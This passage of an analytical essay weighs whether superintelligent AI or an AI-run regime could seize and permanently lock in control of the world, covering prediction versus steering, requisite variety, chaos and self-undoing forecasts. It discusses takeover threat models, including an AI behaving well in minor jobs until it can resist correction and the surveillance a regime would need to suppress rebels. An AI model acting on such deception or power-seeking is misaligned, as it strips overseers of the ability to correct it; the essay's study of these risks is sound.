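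This is strong evidence that a world government relying on human officials and soldiers wouldn't last. The evidence is much weaker for a government whose AI systems do all the essential work, because discontent threatens a state mainly when it can spread to the people the state needs. All 324 states needed human supporters, and none ruled the whole world. We can't learn from their history what would happen if both conditions changed, and more examples of fallen empires wouldn't help much. The answer depends more on whether AI can be made reliably loyal, which is still uncertain.

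### Threats that no one could prevent

Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues that there is probably no such thing. The post defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, even if the agency can delay it. The threat is universal if this is true of every possible agency. If even one such threat exists, no agency can prevent all threats to itself.

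The end of the universe is the most likely thing to end a locked-in order. In a heat death, the universe would reach maximum entropy, and nothing could process information any more. In a Big Rip, ever faster expansion would tear everything into elementary particles and radiation. Some essential resource might also run out earlier. Or the vacuum of space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum could then form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

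The argument is valid, but it does little to show that people could escape a singleton. According to the post, no agency could bring about a universal inevitable threat, because an agency with that power could also choose not to use it, so the threat would not be inevitable for that agency. Rebels and rival states could therefore never use such a threat as a weapon. Bostrom could answer the objection by saying that a singleton need only prevent threats that some agency could prevent.

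The end of the universe would not give anyone back a choice either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a lock-in of values as permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, and they accept that usable resources will run out. As far as they know, standard cosmology does not predict an event like the Big Rip.

Aliens are a more serious threat to permanence, since they might defeat a singleton and survive. Hanson expects any power that dominated the Earth to face competition from them in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". A billion years is still more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that the danger from aliens would also end. In about 150 billion years, space will have expanded so much that nobody could travel beyond the few dozen nearest galaxies, and an institution that controlled all of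 those would never meet an outsider again.

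## The case that predicting the world is not controlling it

Someone has to set up an order before it can last. In Bostrom's account, this happens because a strong enough optimiser achieves its goals, which is the influence link of the chain. Critics of this link can accept that a superintelligence would be a superb forecaster. They object that foreseeing events and bringing them about are different abilities, and that writers on superintelligence move too easily from the first to the second.

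### Why Yudkowsky and Soares join the two

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their division of intelligence into prediction and steering on decision theory. Suppose an agent rates each action by taking every possible outcome, multiplying the value it places on that outcome by the outcome's probability given the action, and adding up the results:

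value of action *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

The probabilities are the agent's predictions. The function *U*, its utility function, describes what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which they take to mean that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either behaves roughly as if it followed this rule or wastes something. (Strictly, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together.)

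Aesop's fox is their example of waste. It jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour, letting its failure change its belief about how they taste. If it later refuses to pay a rabbit a small fee to fetch them, it has either wasted energy by jumping or missed some cheap grapes.

The division matters because good forecasters converge on the same predictions but can still have different aims. More data and computing power may correct an AI's mistaken predictions, but nothing similar corrects *U*. Training can make an AI more capable without bringing its aims any closer to ours. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no simple score for how closely an AI's aims match ours that the AI couldn't game.

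Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't build a superhuman AI that only predicts, because good predictions take planning, and even choosing what to think about first is a kind of steering. To predict the physical world, you may need to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and change course when you find halfway through that you need stronger magnets.

These are good reasons to expect a very capable predictor to also be a capable planner, but they don't show that it would control much. The rule above only ranks the actions an agent can take, so a prisoner who always picked the best of three bad options would follow it perfectly.

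### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

In a review published by Reason on 31 January 2026, Chilson argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition merges understanding and acting into one concept, so that any sufficiently intelligent system counts as a "world-shaping agent" without evidence that real systems would behave like one. Besides the economist who understands markets without directing them, he gives the example of Google Maps, which predicts how long your commute will take but can't clear the traffic. He writes that steering also needs "feedback, memory, actuators, and persistent goals". An actuator is anything that lets a system act on the world, such as a motor.

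This objection defeats the argument that AI will steer better than people because it predicts better and is therefore more intelligent. That argument changes the meaning of "intelligent" partway through. But the book doesn't depend on it. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who has debated Yudkowsky for years, the book treats a superintelligence's ability to destroy humanity as a separate premise and argues for it at length. If intelligence is defined to include steering, a system that only predicts isn't intelligent, but the definition leaves open whether developers will build one that does both.

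Chilson described large language models as "prediction without steering", with no goals and no ability to act. He said the parts of AI agents that plan and carry out tasks were conventional software.

The agents of 2026 have made this claim outdated. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents working together had built an operating system for $916.92. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing with three co-authors in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised the announcement, partly because Google's "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and the company released neither the code nor the logs. But they agreed that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their agreement carries some weight because Kapoor and Narayanan are leading sceptics about superintelligence.

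A model becomes an agent through a scaffold, the layer of code, prompts and tools that gives it memory, feedback and a way to act on its surroundings. People write much of this layer by hand, as Chilson says, but the trained model inside it usually does the planning and chooses the next step. The user's instructions provide a goal, at least for the length of the task. Chilson's list of what steering requires still seems right, but a good predictor turned out to be much closer to meeting those requirements than he thought.

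His reply about experiments has held up better. He writes that a weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but that doesn't mean it can control the weather. Such a model might control where aircraft go to measure a storm. It would then not be a pure predictor, but it would have no influence over the storm.

Chilson also points out that markets already predict and steer with nobody in charge. Prices predict scarcity and direct resources to where people value them most, and the result has been prosperity. This is a good counterexample to the idea that only a single agent with a plan can predict and steer well. It's less reassuring about AI. Markets have served people partly because they depend on people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that dependence.

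### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they would rather not use the word "intelligence". They instead distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to better knowledge and tools.

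This doesn't contradict Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees, which is about why humans came to dominate other apes, not why modern humans have so much more power than earlier humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a two-step chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who hold this fear tend to assume the first step will happen, so they try to make sure that powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step instead. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but think people can limit what AI systems are allowed to do. Their methods include giving each system only the access its job requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

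They expect organisations to do much of this anyway, because a system must prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything important.

This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but a deceptive one might behave well in every minor job until it could get away with behaving badly. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help catch it. They may be right, but good behaviour in minor jobs is still weak evidence about such a system.

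The essay also excludes military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. That is sensible for an essay about ordinary technology, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone asking whether AI could help one group dominate the world. In another newsletter post from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to go through the slow process of adopting AI. The same might be true of someone trying to seize power.

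In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their thesis that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, improving a model doesn't give it ownership of a power station or the legal authority to run one. They add that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. That follows, since they never claimed that capabilities would stall. Evidence that AI systems were gaining money, machinery or authority that people can't take back would count against their view.

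The phrase "are (and should be)" combines a description with a recommendation. A recommended limit protects nobody until someone imposes it, and whoever imposes it can also lift it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the original essay that there will be an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks without human checks. They expect the resulting errors to discourage this, but the errors will do so only if they are frequent and visible enough to hurt the companies responsible.

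They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, again defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. This exception may seem inconsistent, because a self-improving AI would face the same external limits. Narayanan suggests an explanation in a note about a chart of AI development at Anthropic. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do nearly every task that anyone can specify, because they will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He thinks this bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the process. Fully automated self-improvement could remove those points, and the main danger would then be that people could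 no longer decide how much power to give the AI.

### Foresight without means, and control without foresight

Foresight isn't enough for control. An astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead but can't delay it. More often, a forecaster has some influence over an event but not enough to prevent it. Suppose a flood will raise a river by 10 units, and the people downstream can divert only 1. Even with a perfect forecast, the river rises by 9. In general, someone who can offset at most *m* of a larger shock *s* is left with *s* − *m*. Better forecasting can't reduce that remainder, but it can help people prepare for it, for example by moving away from the river.

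Foresight isn't necessary for control either. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, whether the cause is winter or an open window. This is feedback, which means measuring a result and using it to correct the next action. Suppose a shock pushes a system 10 units off target, and a device that makes no forecasts removes half of the remaining deviation each minute. The deviation falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and is about 0.6 after four minutes. The device does much better than the perfect forecaster on the river because it has far more power to change the outcome.

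A thermostat can control a room's temperature without forecasting the weather. It does rely on one prediction, that turning on the heating will warm the room, and if someone wired it backwards, it would make a cold room colder. But the designer made that prediction, and it covers only one action.

Feedback works badly when shocks come too fast. If a new shock of 10 hit the same device every minute, the deviation just after each shock would be 10, then 15, then 17.5, and would keep rising towards 20. Someone who saw each shock coming and could push back by 10 would prevent any deviation. Feedback also fails if the first mistake is fatal. Foresight is therefore most valuable when there is no time or no chance to correct errors, which may well be true of an attempt to seize power from capable rivals.

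### How many responses does control need?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), worked out how many different responses a controller needs. The web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this result, the law of requisite variety, "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences.

Imagine that a disturbance can knock the hour hand of a clock to any of the 12 hours. A controller sees exactly where the hand has landed and wants to return it to 12, but can only leave the hand alone, turn it back one hour, or turn it back two. The controller can get the hand to 12 from 12, 1 or 2. From 3, 4 or 5, it can get the hand to 3, and so on round the clock, so the hand always ends up at 12, 3, 6 or 9.

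No strategy can keep the number of outcomes below four. With 12 disturbances and three responses, the controller must use at least one response for four or more disturbances. The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes, so those disturbances lead to at least four outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To return the hand to 12 every time, the controller would need 12 responses. The controller already has perfect information about where the hand will land, so better prediction would not reduce the number of responses it needs.

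The reference entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule in logarithms and adds a term for passive protection:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here *V* is variety, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes (*E*), disturbances (*D*) or responses (*R*). *K* is the variety that buffering removes before the controller has to act, as when a thick wall keeps out small changes in temperature. In the clock example, V(D) is about 3.58 bits and V(R) about 1.58 (using base 2), which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. If buffering merged the disturbances in pairs, it would remove 1 bit, and the controller could reduce the outcomes to two.

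The law counts less heavily against controlling a whole civilisation than it seems to, because it assumes that each kind of disturbance needs its own response, and that often isn't true. Billions of people can create far more kinds of disturbance than any government has responses, but one response can work for many of them. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet this is normally enough to get it somewhere favourable, without any forecast of where the food is.

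Time also helps a controller. If the controller in the clock example could act six times before the next disturbance, it could turn the hand back by anything from 0 to 12 hours and always return it to 12. The law applies to whole sequences of actions, and there are far more possible sequences than single actions.

More importantly, a ruler doesn't need to control everything to lock in a path. If only two of the 12 disturbances threatened the regime, two suitable responses would be enough to protect it, and the other ten disturbances could go unanswered. The ruler could also reduce the number of disturbances. The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine would do this by keeping dangerous weapons away from everyone else. Requisite variety is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a superintelligence could dictate every detail of the future, but a weak objection to the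 claim that it could lock in a few important features.

### Knowing what each action would do

The best reply to the critics is that prediction includes knowing what would happen if someone took a particular action, and that this knowledge is a form of power.

A safe with a four-digit code shows why. Anyone standing in front of it can enter any of the 10,000 codes. Someone who knows the right code is certain to open the safe on the first try, while someone who has to guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance, even though both have the same physical means. In the notation used earlier, knowing the code lets a person choose the action with the highest P(outcome | *a*).

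Knowledge of this kind is useless when every action has the same result, as it does for the astronomer. It is most useful when a few of the available actions would work very well and almost nobody can tell which. The critics' examples mostly involve people who have no effective action available. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that many situations are like the safe, where an effective action exists but is hard to find, and that a superintelligence would find actions nobody else had thought to look for.

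A capable planner could also start with few resources and use them to gain more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone who could usually predict share prices much better than the market would quickly become extremely rich. A trader who started with $1,000 and gained 1 percent every trading day would have about $12,000 after a year and about $250 million after five. That money could pay for computers, staff and laboratories. Chilson's economist could gain influence without money, by advising a finance minister who acted on the advice.

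But the trader's gains wouldn't continue at that rate. Large trades move prices, and other traders notice and copy them, so the advantage shrinks as the fortune grows. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Warren Buffett, who made $12 billion in six years by investing in Bank of America after its shares fell. Buffett's company had $5 billion to invest and negotiated special terms with the bank, so his success depended a lot on resources he already had.

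The reply therefore works only if the AI has some means to start with. These may be easy to get, because people already give AI agents tools, accounts and money to do useful work. An agent that lacked something might pay or persuade a person to provide it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

To take power for itself, an AI would also need goals that last long enough to make gathering power worthwhile. An agent that only wanted to finish today's task might have little use for power. This is a much smaller obstacle for a group that commands the AI, since the group can supply the long-term goals.

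The hardest condition to meet is weak opposition. A safe's owner can change the code, and probably will after noticing a failed attempt. Chilson argues that markets, societies and ecosystems would react to a superintelligence, so it would be playing a game against many others instead of solving a problem alone. Some opponents would probably have capable AI too.

Opposition matters because it determines whether a planner can recover from mistakes. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of working. If any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time. If the planner can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan succeeds 95 percent of the time. A planner that can retry can therefore do very well with imperfect foresight, while one whose first failure alerts everyone needs much better foresight or far greater strength.

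Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line between the time before an AI can defeat humanity and the time after, when every safeguard must work the first time because people won't get a second chance. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) disagree in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They see a continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world, and place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody can switch it off but it can't conquer anyone. They argue that AI systems would pass through this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people could observe the problems and correct them.

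Barnett and colleagues are right that the means to control events usually grow gradually, and a planner that needs money, factories and allies will find it hard to gather them all unnoticed. But people can correct only the problems they see, and a system that understood its position would have good reason to avoid causing any until it was strong enough to resist correction. Gradual growth also offers less protection if an AI passes through the intermediate stages in weeks, or if the company or government monitoring it wants the power for itself.

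## Are there limits on foresight that no intelligence can pass?

Chilson argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that there are complex systems no mind could efficiently predict. If he is right, even a superintelligence's foresight, the first step toward lock-in, would be limited. The best-understood reason for such a limit is chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially, so exact forecasts fail after a limited time.

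### Twelve bounces

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger analysed a simplified game of pinball for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the disks are at least 5 cm apart. The player tries to keep the ball between them for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles that difference. If the disk has radius *R* and the next disk is a distance *L* away, the balls arrive there at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart. With Heninger's numbers, that is five times *d*.

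Each bounce therefore multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows over 12 bounces to

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm.

This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the middle might miss it.

Measuring the ball's position ten times more precisely makes it possible to follow the ball for only about 1.4 more bounces (log 10 / log 5). Someone who knew the position to a tenth of a millimetre could follow the ball for about three bounces, and with a million times more precision, for about 12. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. The same pattern holds for any chaotic system whose errors grow at a steady exponential rate.

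The figure of 12 bounces depends on Heninger's claim that nobody could ever place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems too strict. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but the principle matters much less for a heavy object than for an electron. For an 80-gram steel ball, the quantum limit is about 22 bounces by a rough calculation. Heninger's main point still holds, because those ten extra bounces would require roughly ten million times more precision.

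### Weather and brains

Heninger applies the same reasoning to the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit on weather forecasting at 10 days, after which historical averages are more accurate than any detailed simulation. The more usual figure is two weeks, which *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later experiments with better models suggest a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

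Weather forecasts may have a stricter limit than pinball forecasts. In pinball, every tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same 1.4 bounces. In the atmosphere, according to the standard theory, smaller errors grow faster, so each gain adds less than the one before. If the first tenfold gain added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, even an endless series of gains would add only eight days.

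Vonich and Hakim challenge this view. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, for dates throughout 2020 to make its forecasts match what had happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. They conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month.

But finding those starting conditions required knowing the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions reduced the four-day error by only 21 percent in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, so many of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's own faults. The experiment is better evidence that good enough starting conditions exist than that any forecaster could find them in advance.

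AI models may also be a poor guide to how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found that they reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. It compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With one-hour steps, error growth was much closer to what the theory predicts, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.

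This suggests that a forecaster can sometimes predict large patterns better by ignoring the details. There is good evidence that detailed weather forecasts have some limit, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that researchers still debate where it lies and how much the butterfly effect matters in practice.

Heninger proposes a much shorter and much less certain limit for the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), chaotic activity in neurons typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second. Experiments have found chaos in single neurons, small networks and sense organs. For example, when a light flashed fewer than nine times a second, the neurons in a retina responded the same way to every flash. Above nine flashes a second, their response repeated only every two flashes, above 12 only every four, and above 15 it became chaotic.

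The evidence on whether the brain as a whole is chaotic is mixed. Electrical recordings show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, but in normal activity chaos is hard to tell from noise. A researcher quoted by RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, called the matter "still a debate". In The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, the neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan explains that neural circuits can reduce their own chaos when a person pays attention.

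Even if much of the brain is chaotic, people are predictable in many ways. A commuter will probably be at work at nine o'clock next Tuesday, even though nobody can predict which of their neurons will be firing. Heninger's argument mainly casts doubt on one kind of manipulation, in which an AI simulates someone's brain exactly, tests thousands of messages on the simulation and sends the one that works best. If the relevant brain activity is chaotic, the simulation would stop matching the person within about a second, but the AI could still learn what usually persuades similar people.

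### Processes with no shortcut

Someone who knew the starting state of a chaotic system perfectly could in principle forecast it forever. But even perfect knowledge wouldn't remove another obstacle, which the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it step by step.

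Compound interest is reducible, because you can calculate what $100 will be worth after 1,000 years at 2 percent as 100 × 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, without working out the balance for each year in between. Wolfram's best-known example of an irreducible process is a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, successive rows form a pattern whose middle column looks random. Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find the millionth colour in that column with much less work than running the rule a million times.

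Computer scientists have proved that no method can greatly shorten certain computations, a property called irreducibility. It is much harder to show that a particular market or political system has this property, so irreducibility is only a plausible limit on predicting human affairs.

It is also a limit on shortcuts, which a fast enough computer may not need. A simulation that ran 1,000 times faster than a market would cover a year of trading in under nine hours, if it started with the right data. A computer couldn't simulate every detail of the world this way, including itself, because it would have to run faster than it does. But many large-scale features don't depend on the details. For example, the pressure of a gas in a tank follows a simple law, even though nobody can track every molecule.

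### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help less as plans reach further ahead, because beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They still accept that AI will far surpass people at many kinds of work.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They think the second would have little or no advantage in long-term strategy, since the first could use AI for everything that rewards fast, accurate analysis. If the same is true of countries, an AI with long-term plans of its own would not easily defeat people who had good AI tools.

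Their evidence from human careers comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. On a scale with an average of about 5, men who later entered various professions had these average scores:

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
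| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |

The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as the doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, but these leaders don't.

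The AI Impacts page on safety arguments makes two good criticisms. First, good rules of thumb are hard to discover and apply, so performing as well as possible may take great skill even when detailed forecasting is impossible. Second, companies may choose leaders partly for other qualities, such as charisma. If companies have to accept less intelligence to get more charisma, leaders will score lower on intelligence than doctors even if intelligence is very useful for leading.

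The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman's argument. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, even though running a larger company probably involves longer plans and more people. All these averages lie within about one standard deviation of one another, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than you might expect, but that the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argues that an AI would need to find only one long-range plan that worked, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists.

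### Correcting instead of forecasting

A limit on forecasting isn't necessarily a limit on what someone can achieve. Heninger argues that the chaos in pinball limits a player's ability, but his own description of professional players suggests otherwise. They catch the ball on a flipper and repeatedly send it up the same high-scoring ramp, away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. They can score well this way even though they can't foresee the ball's hundredth bounce between the disks.

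A player who had to use the disks could correct the ball's path instead. Suppose a magnet under the board brought the ball back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path after every bounce. The error would grow to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the magnet would then reduce it to 0.1 mm again. The error would never exceed 0.5 mm, however many times the ball bounced, and the player would never have to predict more than one bounce ahead.

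The magnet has to correct the ball's path often enough. If it acted only after every third bounce, the error would reach 12.5 mm. After every fourth, the error would reach 62.5 mm, and the ball would already have missed a disk. Early corrections also take much less force, since a 0.1 mm error now grows to 12.5 mm three bounces later.

Some unstable systems don't even need anyone to measure them. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest touch, but it will stay upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. The condition is

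(*aω*)² > 2*gL*,

where *a* is how far the pivot moves either side of its midpoint, *ω* is the angular frequency of the vibration, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the pendulum's length. A 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 22 vibrations a second. Nobody has to forecast which way it will lean, because the vibration makes the upright position stable and the pendulum returns to it after a small push.

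AI Impacts explains that the controller of a chaotic system must be able to counter every kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies before the errors get too large. If the brain amplifies the random motion of individual atoms, complete control of a person would require atom-sized corrections inside their head many times a minute. That seems out of reach, although a ruler who only wanted obedience would not need such complete control.

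People can learn to predict a system and still lack the means to control it, as has happened with the weather. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin proposed using computers first to predict the weather and then to control it. The Transmitter recounts how, in 1947, an American project dropped 80 kg of dry ice on a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The storm turned and hit Georgia, though it may have begun to turn before the aircraft reached it. Forecasts have improved enormously since then, but nobody can yet steer a hurricane.

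### What long-range forecasts are worth

In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) worked out how much the ability to adapt reduces the value of long-range forecasts. In their model, someone chooses an action in every period, and the best action keeps changing. The person loses half the square of the distance between the chosen action and the best one, plus *α*/2 times the square of any change from the previous action. If *α* is 1, a sudden change of four units adds 8 to the loss, while four changes of one unit add 2 in total. Early warning is valuable because it lets the person change course gradually.

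In every period the person receives new forecasts for all future periods. Millner and Heyen ask how the person would divide a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy between the near and the distant future. In their main example, most of it goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little goes to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when changing course is very expensive. This is because events that are ten periods away today will later be one period away, when a good short-range forecast can correct earlier mistakes. Without those later forecasts, the person might put most of the accuracy into the distant future, which is much more uncertain.

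The model has two limits that matter for lock-in. It assumes the person's actions don't alter the environment, and Millner and Heyen say it therefore applies less well to very large actors. A regime that governed the world would be the largest actor, and people would change their behaviour in response to it. The model also leaves out fatal mistakes. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises people to remember that "you can always adjust", but a group whose first attempt to seize power fails may get no chance to adjust.

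### What continuous control would require

Chaos prevents anyone from locking in a future by setting events in motion and then leaving them alone. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice in your next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons against humanity. No intelligence could plan such a chain reliably, because small errors would grow at every step. Founders who tried to settle the next thousand years by arranging today's events and then giving up power would face the same problem.

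A regime that stayed in place and kept intervening would not have this problem. It could let fashions, prices and the weather vary freely as long as the same group held power.

Small accidents can still affect large-scale features, such as who rules a country. In November 1939 fog stopped Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he cut short a speech in Munich to catch a train. A bomb exploded beside the podium 13 minutes after he left. A regime run by many identical AI systems would be much less sensitive to such accidents than one that depends on a single person, because losing any one system would change little. Like the vibrating pivot, this arrangement would keep the regime stable without anyone having to foresee each disturbance.

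A regime can stay in control without knowing who will rebel or why, but it must keep checking for threats often enough to find them before they grow too large to suppress. Suppose a conspiracy starts with one person and doubles every month, and the regime can suppress any group of up to 1,000 people. If the regime checks every six months, it will find at most 64 conspirators. If it checks once a year, it may find 4,096, which is too many to suppress.

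Distance would make control harder. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a response from a government on Earth would arrive more than eight years after the event that prompted it. The government would have to rely on loyal systems stationed there, and better forecasting on Earth would do little to keep them loyal.

The regime would also need sensors wherever a serious threat could develop. Coarse information might be enough for some purposes, such as tracking uranium shipments, which a government could do without reading anyone's letters. But a small group designing a dangerous virus might leave few traces until the virus was nearly finished, so stopping them could require much closer surveillance.

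Finally, it would need the authority or force to act on what it saw. If an AI ran the regime, people would have to give it control over police, weapons or infrastructure, or it would have to take that control. Either would be much easier to notice than a secret plan that worked through an unforeseeable chain of small events, and people who noticed early enough could still refuse or resist.

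## Can people who react to forecasts be forecast and steered?

Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts about themselves by changing their plans. Some philosophers and economists have concluded that human affairs therefore can't be predicted. If they are right, this weakens both the foresight link and the influence link, because even a regime that keeps correcting its course has to know how people will respond to each correction.

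### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a well-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, but nobody can work out today what they will discover only tomorrow, because working it out would mean discovering it today. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. He held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

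This seems right about the content of a discovery but weaker about its consequences. You can't describe a drug that nobody has invented, but you may be able to give good odds that doctors will have a treatment for some disease within ten years.

Popper's argument also applies to a predictor's own future discoveries. A forecaster far ahead of everyone else already knows much of what they will find out later, as a teacher may know which theorem a good class will reach next week. A superintelligence that did nearly all the world's research would therefore have little to fear from other people's discoveries. It still couldn't foresee its own, but it could choose which questions to study and keep the answers secret until it had worked out their effects. If several systems were equally advanced, each would face discoveries by the others that it couldn't foresee. The argument is therefore strongest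 against a plan to win power among capable rivals, and weakest against a ruler who has no rivals and is willing to halt research.

The writer Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single miss proves little, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen about one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a systematic error.

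### Forecasts that undo themselves

A public forecast can turn out wrong because people react to it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic. If a government acts on a forecast of a severe outbreak, the outbreak may be mild and the forecast may look wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025).

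In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can still come true. The forecaster has to allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of an outbreak makes the outbreak happen with probability

0.9 − 0.6*p*.

If the forecaster published 90 percent, people would take so many precautions that the true probability would be 36 percent. If the forecaster published 36 percent, they would relax, and it would be 68 percent. But one forecast is consistent with the reaction it causes:

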